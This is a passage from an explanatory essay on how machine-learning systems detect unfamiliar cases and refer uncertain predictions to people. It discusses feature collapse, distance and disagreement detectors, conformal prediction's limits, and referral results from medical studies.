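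The difficulty appears even in a toy problem from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020). Each case has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Apart from a little noise, the outcome is the sign of $x_1$, and $x_2$ has no effect. The best rule for the past cases therefore ignores $x_2$. Then a case arrives with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1{,}000$.

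No past case was close to this one, yet the rule gives the same prediction as for any other case with $x_1=1$. If $x_2$ is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about such a value, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the rule is right to ignore it. The training data could be identical in both situations, so to decide whether to flag the case, someone must know from another source whether $x_2$ could matter.

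### Differences that training removes

A common kind of detector measures how far a new case is from past ones. In the toy problem, the new case's squared distance from the average past case is $1^2+1{,}000^2=1{,}000{,}001$, compared with about 2 for a typical case, so the new case is easy to detect. But detectors for neural networks usually measure distance between features from the network's earlier layers. Ordinary training keeps what helps predict the outcome, and a network can drop $x_2$ without losing any accuracy. If only $x_1$ is left, the squared distance is 1 and the case looks normal. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use the term "feature collapse" for different inputs ending up with the same internal features.

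In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use photographs to demonstrate the problem. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether a distance score could pick out dogs. The probability that a random dog scored as more novel than a random familiar image was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), the loss of internal features is particularly severe when all the training data come from a single domain.

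One remedy is to make the network respond to changes in its input even when they don't help it to predict. van Amersfoort and colleagues add a penalty during training,

$$\lambda\left[\Big\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c\Big\rVert^2-1\right]^2,$$

where $K_c$ measures how close a case is to the centre of class $c$, the gradient measures how fast the sum of these values changes with the input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages both very abrupt changes and no change at all. With it, their network matched or beat a group of separately trained networks at detecting unfamiliar images in two standard tests. They admit that their explanation for this is speculative, because the penalty doesn't prevent the network from ignoring some directions of change. It can also reduce accuracy, since it may force the network to represent the temperature of the distant planet.

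A lender with a short table can avoid feature collapse by checking the columns directly. If the third column has always been "no", a one-line program can flag the first "yes". This works well for a constant feature but is much less useful when there are many columns.

### When most people are unusual

Suppose the lender records 100 independent features, and each takes a rare value in 1 per cent of people. The share of people with at least one rare value is

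$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63,$$

so a program that flags every rarity will refer 63 per cent of applicants to a loan officer. If each rare value, including a failing employer, occurs in only one person in 1,000, the program flags 9.5 per cent, and about one in 95 of those has a failing employer. Real features are seldom independent. An ill person often has several odd test results at once, for example, so the share with at least one would usually be lower.

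The program has to check combinations of features to catch a redundant feature, and a hundred features form 4,950 pairs. If each feature has a rare value that occurs in 1 per cent of people, and the program has records of 10,000 past borrowers, about 13 per cent of new applicants would have a pair of rare values that no past borrower had.

Someone who understands lending can reduce these numbers by having the program check only the columns that might affect repayment. If it checks five of the 100 columns, it flags about 5 per cent of applicants instead of 63. Choosing these columns requires the same outside knowledge as the toy problem did, and the program misses any fact that the person did not think of.

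Li and colleagues found that software has trouble choosing the useful features by itself. In networks trained on a large image collection, limiting the distance score to the most useful internal features raised the detection score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the new images, and the best choice for one set of new images made detection worse on others.

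Some detectors instead estimate how common each kind of input is and flag the uncommon ones. Models built for this purpose have sometimes given unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. Even with a perfect estimate, a detector would flag rare facts that have nothing to do with the outcome.

Another popular signal is the model's uncertainty about the outcome. Li and colleagues object that this doesn't measure novelty. A borrower with a 50 per cent predicted risk may closely resemble past borrowers, and a model can make a confident prediction about an unfamiliar case, as it did for the woman with the failing employer when the liquidation column never varied.

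After the wage fund closes, measuring rarity or distance does not help detect that the borrower's case is new either, because she resembles 1,000 past borrowers with failing employers. If the lender never recorded employers' condition, no detector can use the record to flag her without also flagging everyone with the same record.

### Disagreement among models that fit the same data

The records often allow many different models, as McCormick's 22 models showed. So the lender can also collect models that fit past cases about equally well and check whether they give different answers for a new applicant.

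For the constant column, suppose the lender draws many values of $w_3$ from the earlier prior, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5, and uses each value in a separate model. The woman's log-odds are $-2.2+w_3$, so a model predicts default for her if its $w_3$ is above 2.2, which happens in about 19 per cent of draws. Almost none of the models predict default for an ordinary applicant with a solvent employer. With the redundant columns, half of the models predict default for the woman. In both cases the disagreement is a good reason to refer her.

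A formerly irrelevant feature causes no such disagreement. Every model that fits the records has a $w_3$ close to zero, so all of them predict repayment, and all are wrong once the fund has closed. Disagreement can reveal a weight that past cases never determined, but not a well-determined weight that has gone out of date.

The models must also differ in the value they give $w_3$. If they all use the same ridge penalty, they all set $w_3$ to zero and agree about the woman. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found this kind of false agreement in a simple two-dimensional problem, where a group of networks was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes and stayed confident far from any training data.

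Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement to monitor a model after its release. Their method, D3M, is meant to raise an alarm when the model's accuracy has probably fallen, without waiting for outcomes. It starts with a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible outputs. From this distribution the method draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for a batch of $m$ cases, and records the largest share of cases on which any set differs from the network's main predictions:

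$$\phi=\max_k\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)}\ne\bar y_i\}.$$

Here $\bar y_i$ is the main prediction for case $i$ and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the prediction in alternative set $k$. The researchers calculate $\phi$ for 1,000 batches of past cases kept out of training, which shows how much disagreement is normal. The method raises an alarm if a new batch's $\phi$ exceeds, say, 90 per cent of those 1,000 values. If nothing has changed, about one batch in ten should cause a false alarm.

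In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to diagnose heart disease on patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, for whom it was less accurate. D3M raised an alarm for 38 per cent of batches of 10 patients, 25 per cent of batches of 20, 69 per cent of batches of 50 and 99 per cent of batches of 200. An older method, Detectron, did better with batches of 20 and 50, but it needs the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs, and the researchers counted only runs in which false alarms on familiar cases stayed below 10 per cent.

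They also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with 900 features, to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on records up to mid-2017 lost little or no accuracy in later six-month periods, and D3M raised few alarms, which helps to avoid alert fatigue. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, who were nearly ten times as likely to die. Accuracy fell as the share of older patients grew, and D3M and the competing methods detected the shift. This was a fairly easy test, since checking the patients' ages would also have revealed the change.

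D3M tests batches, so it can warn a bank about a recession but will rarely single out one applicant. In a batch of 200, the woman can change $\phi$ by at most half a percentage point. The mathematical guarantees also assume that the relation between features and outcome stays the same, which excludes the closure of the wage fund. Even when that assumption holds, detection can fail if the original model is poor, because the alternatives may then disagree with it as much on past cases as on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues prove that larger batches don't solve this.

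### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction attaches a range to each prediction and guarantees how often the ranges contain the true outcome. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains a simple version using a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor fits any model to one part of the past data, then measures its errors on the rest. If the rest contains 99 patients, the doctor takes the 95th smallest error for a 95 per cent guarantee. If that error is 6 points, every new patient gets a range of 6 points either side of the prediction.

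This works if the new patient is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that the order in which the 100 people arrived carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the data or the quality of the model, but it does need exchangeability, and borrowers from before and after the closure of the wage fund are not exchangeable.

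The guarantee is also an average over patients. Barber and colleagues point out that it can hold even if the doctor's ranges are wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. If 4 per cent of patients are under 25, the ranges need to be right for only 99 per cent of the others. In this simple version every range has the same width, so the doctor can't tell from the width that a patient is unusual.

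A patient would prefer a guarantee for people with exactly her features. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. When features vary continuously, almost nobody in the past data has exactly the same values as the new patient, so the data cannot rule out a sudden jump in the outcome at her values. To be right 95 per cent of the time whatever the truth is, a method must allow for every such jump, which makes the expected length of its ranges infinite. With a few yes-or-no features, many people share the same values, and the doctor can calculate a separate range for each group. Even the guarantee the patient wants would exclude feature values with zero probability in the training distribution, so it would not cover the first applicant from a failing firm if such applicants could not occur before.

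A weaker goal is 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least some share $\delta$ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges wide enough to be right for $1-0.05\,\delta$ of all people. If the groups can be as small as 10 per cent of the population, the ranges must be right for 99.5 per cent of people. If they can be as small as one person in 1,000, the figure is 99.995 per cent, and the simple method needs at least 19,999 patients in the second part of the data to give a finite range. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that has to cover every possible group can do much better than this crude one. They show that limiting the groups in advance, for example to patients who are similar by some chosen measure, makes the task more manageable. Research on such compromises continues, for example in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage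 control* (2025).

The pneumonia team had the harder problem of estimating how much a particular patient would gain from hospital care. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026) prove in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* that ranges for such individual effects must also have infinite expected length if they are to hold without further assumptions. This is true even if doctors sometimes give each treatment to every kind of patient and the records include everything that influenced their choice. The problem is that nobody observes the same patient both in hospital and at home.

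### How well referral works

Despite these limits, a rough signal may be good enough for deciding which cases a person should see. In selective prediction, software answers some cases and declines to answer the rest. Language models can do something similar by asking for more information, which many of the mARC questions allowed.

Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, tested referral to a doctor at a German eye clinic. The software examines a scan of the retina and scores how active the disease is from 0 to 100, with a high score meaning that the patient should get an injection. Senior specialists rechecked the cases where the software and the clinic disagreed. The software was wrong in 47 of 412 examinations. When it passed scores from 33 to 64 to a doctor, it referred 89 examinations, and 25 errors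 remained among the other 323. Referral caught 22 of the 47 errors, which took about four reviews for each error caught. (The paper gives a higher figure, 36 of 61, but those 61 errors include cases that the referral test left out.) In 20 of the 25 remaining errors, the software recommended waiting when the patient needed an injection.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports a similar test using doctors' notes on bone and joint problems, and *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* reports one that simulated referrals to a dermatologist. The last column of the table is calculated from the papers' figures.

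| Test | Cases referred | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on cases not referred | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye scans (Rothaus and colleagues) | 22% | 88.6% | 92.3% | 47% |
| Orthopaedic notes | 28% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 60% |
| Skin lesions | 20% | 92.4% | 98.2% | 81% |

Referring the same number of cases at random would have caught only 20 to 28 per cent of the errors, so the scores are clearly useful. But an error counted as caught if a person would have seen the case, whether or not they would have corrected it. The tests also used past cases, and they mainly measure how well a score picks out ambiguous cases of a familiar kind.

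The eye study includes a small test of unrecorded features. The software's only input is the current scan. In 17 further examinations, the specialists' decision depended on something other than the disease activity on the scan, such as a patient's refusal of treatment, very poor remaining sight or a different eye disease. The software was wrong in 14 of the 17, each time recommending an injection that the specialists did not. Rothaus and colleagues left these examinations out of the referral test, so the 47 per cent in the table doesn't cover such cases. A middling score might have sent some of them to a doctor, but only by luck, because a refusal doesn't change the scan.

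Referral can also leave people with most of the work. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading* describes how a Dutch team led by Verboom tested a breast cancer screening system on 41,469 past examinations. The software decided alone only when its confidence was high, and two radiologists read the rest. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9 per cent of examinations, while cancer detection and the number of women recalled stayed close to the usual levels. Healthcare in Europe shows the one cancer found in screening that the software would have missed when its confidence was high. The saving is large for a national programme, but in a press release from RSNA, the North American radiology society, Verboom said "We're not there yet" about sending women home without any radiologist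 reading their images.

The saving was smaller with prostate scans. In *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, software could do 20 per cent of the work at one hospital and 10 per cent at another, but only if the hospitals accepted up to ten percentage points more false alarms. With a limit of five points, the saving was not statistically significant at any of the three hospitals.

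*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a randomised trial with 2,164 patients in which a chatbot handled hospital reception and called a nurse when it detected uncertainty. A later check found 40 uncertain or potentially harmful answers, six of which the chatbot had failed to flag.

*READY or Not* (2026) points out that the share of cases referred does not show what happens to them afterwards. A person may also overlook the decisive fact, or see one that isn't there, as most of the bail judges apparently did. Withholding a doubtful prediction can itself affect the decision. In an experiment with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding such predictions reduced the overall harm from trusting wrong ones but led clinicians to miss more cases of disease. In Germany's national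 breast screening programme, software can warn a radiologist who is about to pass a suspicious image as normal, and the radiologist can reject the warning. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, finding out whether the rejected warnings were false alarms or missed cancers will take two to three years of follow-up.
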